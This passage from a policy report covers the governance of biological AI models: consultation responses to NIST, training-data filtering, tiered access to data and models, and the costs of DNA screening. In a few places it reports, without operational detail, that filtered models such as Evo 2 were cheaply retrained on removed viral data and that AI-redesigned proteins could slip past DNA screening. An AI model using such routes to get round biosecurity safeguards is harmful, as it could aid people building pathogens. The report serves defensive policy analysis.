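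### Where the respondents agreed and clashed

All four wanted better ways to test the models. EBRC and the Johns Hopkins center disagreed about access to data, but both thought experts should review some projects before anyone builds the model. The center wanted to extend this review to private research.

They also disagreed about what to test. EBRC wanted to prioritize measuring "uplift", how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. The Forum likewise recommended testing whether chem-bio models remove the obstacles an attacker would face. The Johns Hopkins center doubted that uplift trials made sense for a biological design tool used alone. The greatest danger of such a tool is that it might produce something new, and it is unclear what the comparison group should use instead.

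The center proposed adapting tests that developers already run. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had compared versions trained with and without data on worrying viruses. The version trained without the data was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but still worked well on other proteins. The center pointed to 217 existing datasets that evaluators could use for similar tests on other models.

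Like Bloomfield and colleagues, the center wanted evaluators to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. It added that just asking a design tool for its most dangerous designs might give testers a previously unknown harmful sequence, and that other governments might mistake such work for a weapons programme. It also advised keeping detailed results private. An agency could easily lack this practical knowledge, which is a good argument for consultation even if the respondents cannot agree on a policy.

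NIST had defined chem-bio models as those that help with "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The center also advised removing the word "novel", because every model draws on existing data and it is hard to say when a design counts as new. If a binding rule used NIST's definition, a developer could avoid the rule by arguing that a model's designs were not new enough.

### What came of the answers

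NIST said only that the responses "may inform" its approach to testing and safeguards. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), a web notice last updated in February 2025, mentions no result. The responses may have influenced NIST's work in ways that are not public, but there is no obvious sign of guidance based on them.

At least one official involved, Stephanie Guerra, NIST's contact for the request, continued to work on the problem. She joined a second NIST scientist, the Harvard geneticist George Church and others in calling for developers to build safeguards into their models (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools*). Consultation can help create such contacts between officials and researchers, though a journal article does not commit any agency to act.

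The 2026 policies adopted few of the respondents' proposals for models. EBRC and the Johns Hopkins center had both suggested reviewing risky models before development, but the High-Risk Research Policy does not regulate most computational work. The Center for AI Policy's request for compulsory DNA screening came closer to being adopted, since federal grant-holders will have to use suppliers that screen. However, the White House had adopted a funding condition before NIST asked its questions.

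NIST's limited powers partly explain this, because the agency could not impose the binding rules that some respondents wanted. A new administration with different priorities for AI also took office seven weeks after the deadline.

### NIST's guidance on misuse of AI models

NIST has consulted twice on a broader document, AI 800-1, about how developers can prevent misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The first draft appeared in July 2024. The software industry association SIIA responded that nobody could yet measure misuse risks well, and that NIST should label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. It also objected that the draft treated different models too similarly. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, used its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to ask for a way to report misuse after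 a model's release, and to ask NIST to consider how misuse could spread through systems of several AI agents.

NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that January. According to NIST, it included changes based on the earlier comments and a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Responses to the request on chem-bio models were due only six weeks before publication, so they may have come too late to affect the appendix much.

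At least one commenter, the Center for AI Policy, noted that several changes in the second draft matched its earlier suggestions. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed more detail on the stages of a model's life and wider advice for companies in the AI supply chain. Others may have suggested the same things, so this does not prove that the group's own letter caused the changes, but it does support NIST's statement that it had revised the draft in response to comments.

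Consultation had improved the revised draft but could not guarantee the draft's future, and it soon lost much of its political backing. NIST had written it to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft appeared. NIST still accepted comments until March. According to a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), the project was still active in August 2025.

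### Consultation before the White House policies

The 2024 policy on dual-use research followed more than two years of consultation. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) dates the start of this process to February 2022, when the White House asked the biosecurity advisory board to review the existing rules. The board consulted experts, considered public comments, and in early 2023 recommended that the government combine its policies and review a wider range of research.

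Many virologists thought the proposed range was too wide and would catch useful work such as vaccine development. Some also complained that the board lacked expertise in virology. OSTP then asked for public comment on the recommendations, including whether in silico research should need a risk assessment and review. The board had recommended only that the government keep assessing the risks and benefits of such work. The final policy went further by encouraging institutions to oversee models that could help design dangerous pathogens, but did not require it.

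OSTP may have chosen this middle course because of the comments, though the published sequence of events cannot prove it. The 2026 policy, issued under a different administration, also avoided compulsory oversight of most computational research, even though OSTP does not appear to have published a draft for comment. That gives some reason to doubt that the comments led to the earlier choice.

Public comments might still have improved the 2026 policy. A university compliance officer who read a draft could have pointed out its inconsistent deadlines and instructions on review bodies before it took effect.

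OSTP does not appear to have published a draft of the 2026 Screening Policy either, but in July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation urged it to replace suppliers' own statements of compliance with independent assessments. The group wanted assessors to audit suppliers and try to get past their sequence and customer checks. The final policy includes outside verification and test attacks, although it gives NIST a larger role than the market of private assessors the group had proposed. The group's advice may have influenced the policy, but EBRC's workshops had found similar weaknesses, and the White House's AI Action Plan had also rejected reliance on voluntary statements.

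NIH's proposed biosafety policy offers a better chance to measure the effect of comments. Once the policy is final, readers can check whether it still covers natural pathogens and still requires NIH to approve each institution's assurance of compliance. Universities are likely to object to any part that adds paperwork. If NIH changes those parts and explains why, that will be good evidence that consultation affected a binding funding condition.

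### What researchers say when someone asks them

Interviews can reach people who would never answer a government notice. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organisations, in which 76% were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology and 74% wanted clearer standards for governing it. If the participants were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. But people who agree to an interview about AI misuse probably care more about it than their colleagues do, which could distort the results by much more. The figures also combine scientists with policy specialists, and officials cannot infer from a wish for clearer standards whether those standards should be binding.

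Walsh and Gronvall's interview study is smaller but reveals more about what researchers want. Between May and July 2024, the team approached 84 people, most of whom had written about virology policy. They interviewed 21 and analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. Almost all the interviewees opposed creating a list of experiments that nobody should carry out on a computer. Most wanted experts in virology and AI to help draft policies, rather than comment after officials had written them.

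Very few of the virologists knew much about current policy debates on AI and biology, even though the team had mostly chosen people who had published on virology policy. Many also expected their opinions to change. Agencies could therefore learn a lot from them about viruses and laboratory work, but less about how to test an AI model. Most of the people the team approached did not take part in the study. Of these, 54 never replied, and some of those who declined thought they knew too little about AI.

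Most interviewees said they would need laboratory evidence before they believed that a model could design a new pathogen. That is a reasonable scientific standard, but the Johns Hopkins center had advised against producing such evidence because the test could create something dangerous. Officials who consult both groups will have to decide how much proof they can safely ask for. Several virologists also found the term "novel pathogen" in the 2024 policy too vague, and the center had similarly objected to "novel" in NIST's definition. Drafters have good reason to change the word because both groups object to it despite having different concerns.

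Researchers in other parts of biotechnology may not have thought much about these questions. In the interview study *Integrating safety, security, sustainability, and social responsibility principles into the U.S. bioeconomy*, only a few participants were interested in biosecurity. They recommended better training and practical tools, and wanted the government to encourage or require measures such as DNA screening. An open invitation to comment would probably attract people like them and miss the majority, who might still have to follow the resulting rules.

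### Who is missing

Small laboratories were easy to miss in the 2024 request because answering its 23 technical questions usefully took time and staff. The Johns Hopkins center's response ran to more than 20 pages, which a graduate student who maintains a protein model would struggle to match. The center suggested a coordinating body that could represent the hundreds of groups developing biological models to the government, as the Frontier Model Forum does for large AI companies. The body could also pass questions back to developers, including those who publish open-source models and would lose the most from limits on releasing weights.

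The four responses included little input from chemists, although NIST had asked about chemical models too. The Johns Hopkins center limited its recommendations to biology, and the Forum concentrated on biological threats. EBRC mentioned chemistry but represents synthetic biologists. NIST therefore learned much more from the responses about viral proteins than about how to stop someone from using a drug-discovery model to find poisons. Özcan and colleagues argue that specialists in fields such as chemical weapons should have a central role in governing AI. They suggest bringing these specialists into AI safety bodies or pairing those bodies with national security agencies. The second option would let experts discuss details that they could not put in a public comment, but it would be harder for outsiders to check.

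Scientists in poorer countries have even less influence over American rules, though the rules can affect the DNA they buy and the partners they work with. Anyone abroad can usually respond to a US request for information, but few are likely to see the notice or have time to answer it. Expert groups can reach these scientists more directly. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* has signatories from Nigeria's biotechnology agency, a Nigerian centre for the genomics of infectious diseases, and several Chinese institutions. Most probably joined through professional contacts, so scientists without such contacts could still be left out. Agencies could reach more of them by asking a few short questions through national academies and scientific societies, and by publishing what they changed in response.

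## Should risky biological data and findings be shared openly?

EBRC and the Johns Hopkins center both accept that most biological data should stay open. In their replies to NIST, they disagreed about restricting access to a small part of it, mainly data that links changes in a virus to its effects on people.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how open sharing can speed up vaccine development. In January 2020 a researcher in China published the new virus's genome without asking the government's permission, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins recounts in Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. Vaccine designers could start work at once. They also knew which protein to target, because scientists had published years of research on the related virus that caused SARS. Nobody could have predicted exactly who would need that research, which is a problem for any system that requires people to justify access.

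AI strengthens the case for some restrictions because people who can't interpret a dataset themselves may still benefit from it by using a model trained on it. The National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets, so whoever controls the data has some control over what the tools can do. The most sensitive data is expensive to produce and comes from relatively few laboratories. But control over the data ends once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out.

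### What happens when developers leave data out

Some developers already restrict data by excluding it from training. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says the model performed almost at random on tests involving the viruses its developers had left out. But there was no otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data for comparison, so the exclusion may not explain all of that weakness.

Researchers at Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran a more careful test. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), they trained protein models of five sizes from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good as the others on the rest. The gap on viral tasks widened as the models grew. Scaling up made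 the unfiltered models better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models made only about a third of that gain. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved nearly as much as the unfiltered ones.

Much of the performance loss was in retroviruses, and some other viral families showed almost no change in the mutation tests. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, at a computing cost that almost any laboratory could afford. That cost rose with model size, so much larger models might be harder to restore. The estimate excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. The tests measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

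Excluding data from language models has similar limits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of medium-sized language models. The models were no worse at unrelated subjects, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models whose safeguards were added later. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo even this exclusion cheaply, and the models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool.

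Excluding data from a model's training works much better if people cannot easily get the missing data. Rice University reports that a user put human virus data back into Evo 2 within a month of its publication, as had happened with the first Evo model. A finding by Maiwald and colleagues is more encouraging for efforts to control the data itself. When they left out only some viruses, the model mostly got worse at those virus families and did not fill the gap by learning from others. A developer who lacks data on a particular family may therefore struggle to make up for it.

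### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a proposal by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues to control risky biological data before AI developers can get it. A longer version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but work in a level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce level 3 data.

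| Level | What falls in it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, whose access the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect and how long they survive outside a host | Users who have proved their identity |
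| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that probably infect people spread, cause disease and evade immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a stated purpose |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance and accept the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system that lets them run code on data they cannot download. Staff would check results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Training a large AI model in such a system would need far more computing power. Access to the trained model would also have to be controlled, since publishing its weights could give others the abilities that the restrictions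 were meant to contain.

The rules would cover only new data, because researchers would otherwise lose databases they already use, and restricting widely copied data would achieve little. But the sequences used to retrain Evo 2 would therefore stay public. The proposal would mainly affect future experiments that measure what mutations do, because Bloomfield and colleagues expect that data to contribute most to dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

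Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would be at BDL-0, and that perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer would produce data for the top levels. Nobody keeps a comprehensive record, so these figures could be well off, especially for private companies.

### Who would classify the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls on Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that specify which virus families, types of data and quantities fall under each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the decision. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. The rules would also apply to private laboratories. If Congress did not act, NIH could begin with its own grant-holders.

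Bloomfield and colleagues propose that researchers have a guaranteed deadline for decisions on classification and access, and a right to appeal to an independent body. They want these guarantees because of NIH's experience with human genetic data. Its committees can take months to answer a request, some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. The proposal does not say how long the deadline would be, and its length would matter a great deal to a doctoral student with three years of funding.

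The idea goes back to a 2025 meeting for the anniversary of Asilomar, which Pannu and Bloomfield discuss in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed the general principle of controlling data to prevent the misuse of AI. They did so before the framework's five levels were published, but some news coverage made their support sound more specific. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, and *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) described the proposal as an open letter. One statement from the meeting did suggest tiered "data access levels", but a statement needed the support of only 10% of attendees to be published.

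The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exception would be hardest to apply in the early months. In January 2020 nobody knew that the new virus would cause a pandemic. Studies of how its spike protein attached to human cells could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. To avoid delaying vaccine work, an expert panel would have had to open the data before it knew how serious the threat was. Officials could avoid this delay by keeping data on any newly discovered human virus open until the panel decided otherwise. That would help vaccine developers, but it would also release data on a virus that had no vaccine yet.

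American officials may have a chance to build such tiers into new systems. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, calls for a single point of entry to high-quality biological data and standards that make the data ready for AI. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes replacing federal agencies' incompatible data agreements with one tiered framework. Pooling data makes it more useful to honest researchers, but also to anyone who steals it. Access checks would be easier to add at the start than after thousands of people rely on the system.

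### Managed access to the models

Controls on data have little effect on models that already exist. NTI has drawn on interviews with developers, funders and other experts to propose a system of managed access for these models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides biological design tools into four levels of risk. The checks on users depend on the tool's level and on whether users can download the whole model or only send requests to a copy on the host's computers.

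| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of organism, without laboratory tests of its designs | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
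| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks are looser for a hosted copy because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual requests.

The level 3 example closely resembles the gene therapy team's project described earlier. Under this framework, the team could let any identifiable, legitimate user send requests to the model. Users who wanted to download it would also have to give a reason. The framework is stricter than current practice for general models such as Evo 2, which anyone can download even though it would be at level 2 or above.

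Each higher level requires stronger proof that the user is legitimate. At level 2, an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of the user's affiliation may be enough. At level 3, the host might check an identity document or hold a video call, then look for publications or other signs that the person works in science. At level 4, the host would also check the project, for example by examining grant documents or contacting a colleague. DNA suppliers often ask for more when a customer orders a sequence from a dangerous pathogen, including approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

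These checks could easily be unfair. A researcher at a famous university has a recognised email address and a list of publications, while an equally honest scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have neither. Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria and free or cheap access, and one of their interviewees wanted each applicant to be assessed by a person instead of an automated system. They also argue that a hosted model can be more accessible than an open one. A laboratory without programmers or powerful computers can download a large model but may be unable to run it.

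But hosting makes users dependent in a different way, because whoever runs the service can withdraw it. Interviewees thought that some foreign scientists would find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. Some scientists might also hesitate to give their names, fearing that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

Developers have little incentive to adopt the framework. Most journals and many funders expect open data and tools, and several people interviewed by Carter and Butchello had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, adds that universities took years to start giving credit for open-source software and still rarely value a restricted release. The laboratory would also have to keep the service running after its grant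 ended. Carter and Butchello propose that funders pay for hosting. Without that money, a university team has good reasons to release its model openly instead.

### Three decisions about what to publish

Scientists faced the problem of dangerous findings before biological AI models were useful. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review them. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

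The journals did not have to follow the advisory board's advice, but they delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. The officials found no workable system, partly because it was unclear who would choose the recipients. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a further delay. The advisory board then examined revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam one. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Only the Dutch government used legal powers, requiring the Rotterdam team to get an export licence for its paper.

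The 2022 paper on a drug-discovery model and toxic molecules described an exercise that scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, carried out with the company's model for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Without a public argument of this kind, they and their co-authors published the warning but withheld the list of molecules and the altered model. American policy on dual-use research applied to laboratory experiments with certain pathogens and toxins, so it did not cover the work. The paper still alerted governments and chemists to the problem, but outsiders could not check how many of the molecules would be poisonous or how many a chemist could make.

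In 2025 *Science* published a study of whether AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening. Before publication, the team, led by Microsoft researchers, shared its findings in confidence with the makers of screening software so that they could improve their products. The team also judged that some of its data and tools could help someone evade screening. According to Carter and Butchello, Microsoft arranged tiered access to this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation. The journal accepted the arrangement, and IBBIS handles requests for access.

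That arrangement provided an organisation ready to decide who could see the details, which officials had lacked in 2012. Its task was also easier, because the people who most obviously needed the data were a fairly small group of screening specialists, whereas influenza researchers and public health agencies worldwide had an interest in the bird flu results. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organisation that had a very similar study and planned to check each applicant's identity, affiliation and reasons, and to require a signed agreement. It worried about the staff time and legal fees, even though it expected to share only one set of materials. A journal that wanted to do the same for dozens of papers a year would need a permanent service.

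### Sharing warnings about threats

AI companies hold another kind of sensitive information, including ways around their safeguards and signs that a user may be planning an attack. Publishing it may help attackers, but if each company keeps it private, someone blocked by one chatbot can try the same method on the next.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, and outsiders see little of what the members share, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Companies also have reasons to withhold information. A report about a dangerous ability may reveal how good an unreleased model is, and competition law makes rivals cautious about what they discuss. Sharing details about a suspicious user also raises privacy problems, especially if the person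 turns out to be a legitimate virologist.

Some companies also share information with governments before they release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the American and British AI institutes test their models and safeguards, and have fixed weaknesses the institutes found. Governments can contribute intelligence about attackers that no company has. Similarly, Pannu says CAISI has access to intelligence that developers lack when they decide which abilities to test for.

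Most academic developers of biological models belong to neither arrangement. One of the main recommendations in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) was a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could exchange information. Universities would need a place in it too, because a team that discovered a dangerous ability in its own protein model would otherwise have to work out alone whom to tell.

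### How outsiders can check what they cannot see

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a company withholds the details of a biological test, readers cannot tell whether the test was too easy or whether the company interpreted the result fairly. A government board could classify too much data, and the scientists best able to object might not be allowed to see it.

Researchers do not yet agree on how much they need to withhold. Both recent studies of excluding data from training involved staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, but they made opposite choices about publication. O'Brien and colleagues released their language models, data and code so that others could study the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues described their methods in detail but withheld their models, filtered data and retraining code, because they had shown that retraining could undo the safeguard cheaply. Each team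 had to decide for itself what to release, and both decisions may have been right because the projects carried different risks.

Managed access can preserve some outside checking if reviewers qualify for access. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible, even for the riskiest tools. A journal could then ask two or three reviewers to examine the full model while readers saw only a description. This would catch many errors, but it would not replace the scrutiny of hundreds of scientists who use a published model and find where it fails.

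## What do the rules cost legitimate research, and can design lower the cost?

Most people who order DNA, study viruses or ask a chatbot about toxins mean no harm, so nearly all the everyday burden of biosecurity rules falls on honest researchers. The best figures on this burden are for DNA screening. Much less is known about how often scientists delay or drop experiments because of a rule, or how often AI models wrongly refuse biology questions.

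### What DNA screening costs

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three options: voluntary guidance, a condition on EU research grants, and a law covering suppliers and their professional customers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work to strengthen screening, helped pay for the study.

Suppliers that screen voluntarily now wrongly reject fewer than one order in 100,000. RAND expects them to become more cautious once a mistake could break the law. Compliance staff at screening companies predicted that their systems would flag 0.5–4% of orders and that reviewers would release 95–99% of those. RAND calculates that these more cautious suppliers would refuse between 1 and 11 legitimate orders in every 10,000.

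RAND assumes checking a flagged order costs €100, although some companies report paying about $20 to check a customer. It estimates each lost order costs the EU about €1,000, with a range of €100 to €3,100. The loss depends on whether the researcher drops the experiment, makes the DNA in-house, moves the work abroad or finds a supplier that ignores the law.

Besides wrongly refused orders, RAND expects a law to reduce the number of DNA orders by 0.6%, because DNA would cost more and some researchers would avoid the paperwork or leave the EU. That is at least five times as many orders as suppliers would refuse by mistake, so much of the loss to research would remain even if a screening tool never raised a false alarm.

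If suppliers passed on all their costs, buying DNA would become about 20% more expensive. But DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of a research budget, so the total cost of research would rise by at most 0.2%. The increase would vary widely between teams, because a team that orders thousands of designs to test a protein model spends a far larger share of its budget on DNA than one that orders a few genes a year.

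The table gives RAND's yearly averages over ten years.

| | Voluntary guidance | Funding condition | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €38 million | €140 million | €660 million |
| Part of the cost due to lost or delayed research | €1.4 million | €51 million | €310 million |
| Expected benefit | €180 million | €920 million | €4.1 billion |
| Net benefit | €140 million | €780 million | €3.5 billion |
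| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

RAND's detailed results put the law's net benefit at an average of €3.5 billion a year over ten years. Its summary gives the average as €4.6 billion, which the detailed results list for 2036 alone. The funding condition would return nearly €7 in benefits for each €1 spent, compared with about €6 for the law, but the law would stop almost six times as many attacks. Most attackers who still succeeded would do so by ordering from abroad.

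### Where the £3.50 estimate comes from

Supporters of an American screening law often cite Hovde and colleagues, who report that each £1 spent on compulsory screening in Britain would bring about £3.50 in security benefits by lowering the risk of pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents. The researchers expect a broadly similar result in the United States because few of the inputs are specific to Britain.

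The figure comes from a cost-benefit analysis that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in December 2025. The government has not adopted it. In a written answer in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister Lord Vallance said officials had invited the think tank to present its analysis, but he did not endorse any number. He said the government was still monitoring how many people followed its voluntary guidance.

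RAND adapted the British model for the EU, changing some of the inputs, so the European study shows how such an estimate works. The model multiplies the yearly chance of a biological disaster by the harm it would do, the chance that it would start with a DNA order in the EU, and the chance that screening would stop it. Because more than 200 inputs are uncertain, RAND ran the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every input from a plausible range.

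The most important input is the chance of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. RAND uses about 1% for 2027, based on a survey in which experts put the yearly chance at 1.5% given current AI capabilities. RAND values the harm to the EU at €12–28 trillion. Readers who think AI adds little to the danger will want a lower probability, but a law's costs would exceed its benefits only if the probability were below 0.06%.

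RAND also calculated that the law would fail if fewer than 20% of orders complied, or if it drove away or stopped more than 11% of current research. RAND expects it to drive away or stop 0.6%.

Preventing accidents accounts for about 44% of the law's benefits. RAND assumes that about half of all the risk comes from accidents, and that half of those would happen in laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens. Screening would not affect approved laboratories, since they could still buy what they needed, but RAND assumes it would prevent almost all accidents elsewhere. That is a strong assumption, but the benefits of preventing attacks alone would still be more than three times the costs.

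RAND's estimate of the costs could be too low. It includes the value of experiments that researchers delay, abandon or move, but not all of the long-term effects on innovation. If an abandoned experiment would have led to a vaccine ten years later, the estimate would leave out most of the value of that vaccine.

In about 7% of the simulations the law did more harm than good, and the average net benefit ranged from a loss of €400 million a year to a gain of €14 billion. In most years people would see only the costs, because the benefit comes from preventing a rare disaster. When RAND adapted the British model for the EU, the ratio rose from about 3.5 to about 6. Screening is probably worth its cost, but both ratios are uncertain. Neither ratio applies to rules on AI models or to the High-Risk Research Policy, which would affect different researchers in different ways.

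### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

Even accurate screening creates work for honest customers. Suppose suppliers receive one million orders in a year, ten of which are malicious, and their software flags 95% of the malicious orders and 1% of the honest ones.

- Malicious orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Honest orders flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 honest orders to catch nine or ten malicious ones, so only about one flagged order in 1,050 would be malicious. The software is fairly accurate, but honest orders are so much more common that its false alarms would far outnumber the malicious orders it catches.

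At RAND's figure of €100 a check, the reviews would cost about €1 million, or €1 for each order placed. That is cheap if even one of the ten malicious orders could start an epidemic. But the cost would fall unevenly, since a virologist working on vaccines might have to explain most of her orders, while a plant breeder might never have one flagged.

The result is sensitive to both rates. If the software flagged 4% of honest orders, the top of the range that RAND's experts predicted, reviewers would face about 40,000 false alarms. Nobody knows how many malicious orders suppliers receive. If only one order in a million were malicious, reviewers would still have to examine about 10,000 honest orders while staying alert for a single malicious one.

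Suppliers could reduce the work by running a second automatic check on flagged orders before a person looks at them. Assume that this check clears 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the malicious orders. Alternatively, suppliers could let customers with verified status skip the review. Assume that these customers account for 80% of the false alarms, and that one of the ten attackers has also obtained verified status.

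| System | Honest orders to review | Malicious orders that reach a reviewer | Honest orders for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10,000 | 9.5 | About 1,050 |
| Second check | 1,000 | 9.0 | About 110 |
| Verified customers skip review | 2,000 | 8.6 | About 230 |
| Both changes | 200 | 8.1 | About 25 |

With both changes, reviewers would have 98% less work and would miss between one and two more malicious orders. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those orders contain. A supplier could reasonably accept it for a moderately dangerous toxin but require a full review of any order that matched smallpox.

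The second check helps only if it uses different information from the first. If both checks compare an order with the same database of pathogens, the second will repeat most of the first one's mistakes. A check on what the sequence does, or on whether it fits the customer's published work, would clear more legitimate orders.

Hovde and colleagues propose a version of verified status, which they compare to the "precheck" lanes at American airports. The government would give approved screeners a secure list of institutions registered to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers who had already shown a legitimate need for such sequences would be exempt from further screening. This would help the scientists whose orders screening flags most often. On RAND's assumptions, it would also give up little protection against accidents, because screening does not stop approved laboratories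 from buying dangerous DNA.

Its weakness is that an insider could misuse it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and someone in that position would probably have qualified. A safer version would spare verified customers the questions and documents but still screen their sequences and keep the records. Investigators could then trace a misused order, and the supplier could still query one that did not fit the laboratory's usual work.

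### Experiments that stop altogether

The High-Risk Research Policy can delay or prevent an experiment, so it probably burdens each project much more than DNA screening does, and the burden is harder to measure. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the NIH pause to June 2025. Under that pause, a researcher with a three-year grant would have lost about half of the grant period by December 2026. Some of that time is hard to recover even if the project resumes, because trained staff may have found other jobs.

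Unclear wording also hinders legitimate research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such research, told the journal *Science* that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. A critic in the same article suspected that the government wanted to discourage infectious disease research in general. Whatever the motive, a vague rule can have this effect, because a researcher who is unsure whether an experiment counts as dangerous may choose another topic. Nobody records the projects that go unproposed for this reason.

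Some specialists fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which objected to the policy's broad definitions and warned that ending such research would make outbreaks harder to handle. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer that the government invest in safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

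These are predictions, and the society represents scientists whose grants are at stake. The administration replies that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics is still allowed. But scientists sometimes look for mutations that let a virus escape a vaccine, to learn whether the vaccine will keep working, and disrupting a vaccine is one of the policy's seven dangerous outcomes. A review might delay such a project for months even if the project is acceptable in the end. The exemption for in silico research covers teams that only model the mutations, though many will eventually want to test their predictions.

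The 2026 Screening Policy has had a warmer reception. Kevin Esvelt welcomed it but expects a huge increase in work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to 王. Much of this work will probably involve purchasing, because universities will have to make sure that every laboratory uses certified suppliers. A large university can hire someone to do this, but at a small college the same officer may also inspect laboratories and train staff, so extra paperwork could leave less time for preventing accidents.

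Gigi Gronvall supports screening but told *Science* that it was only one measure among many, and that more money should go to vaccines and hospital preparedness. By the same reasoning, any biosecurity rule can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of staff and money if spending them elsewhere would save more lives.

### Biology questions that AI models refuse

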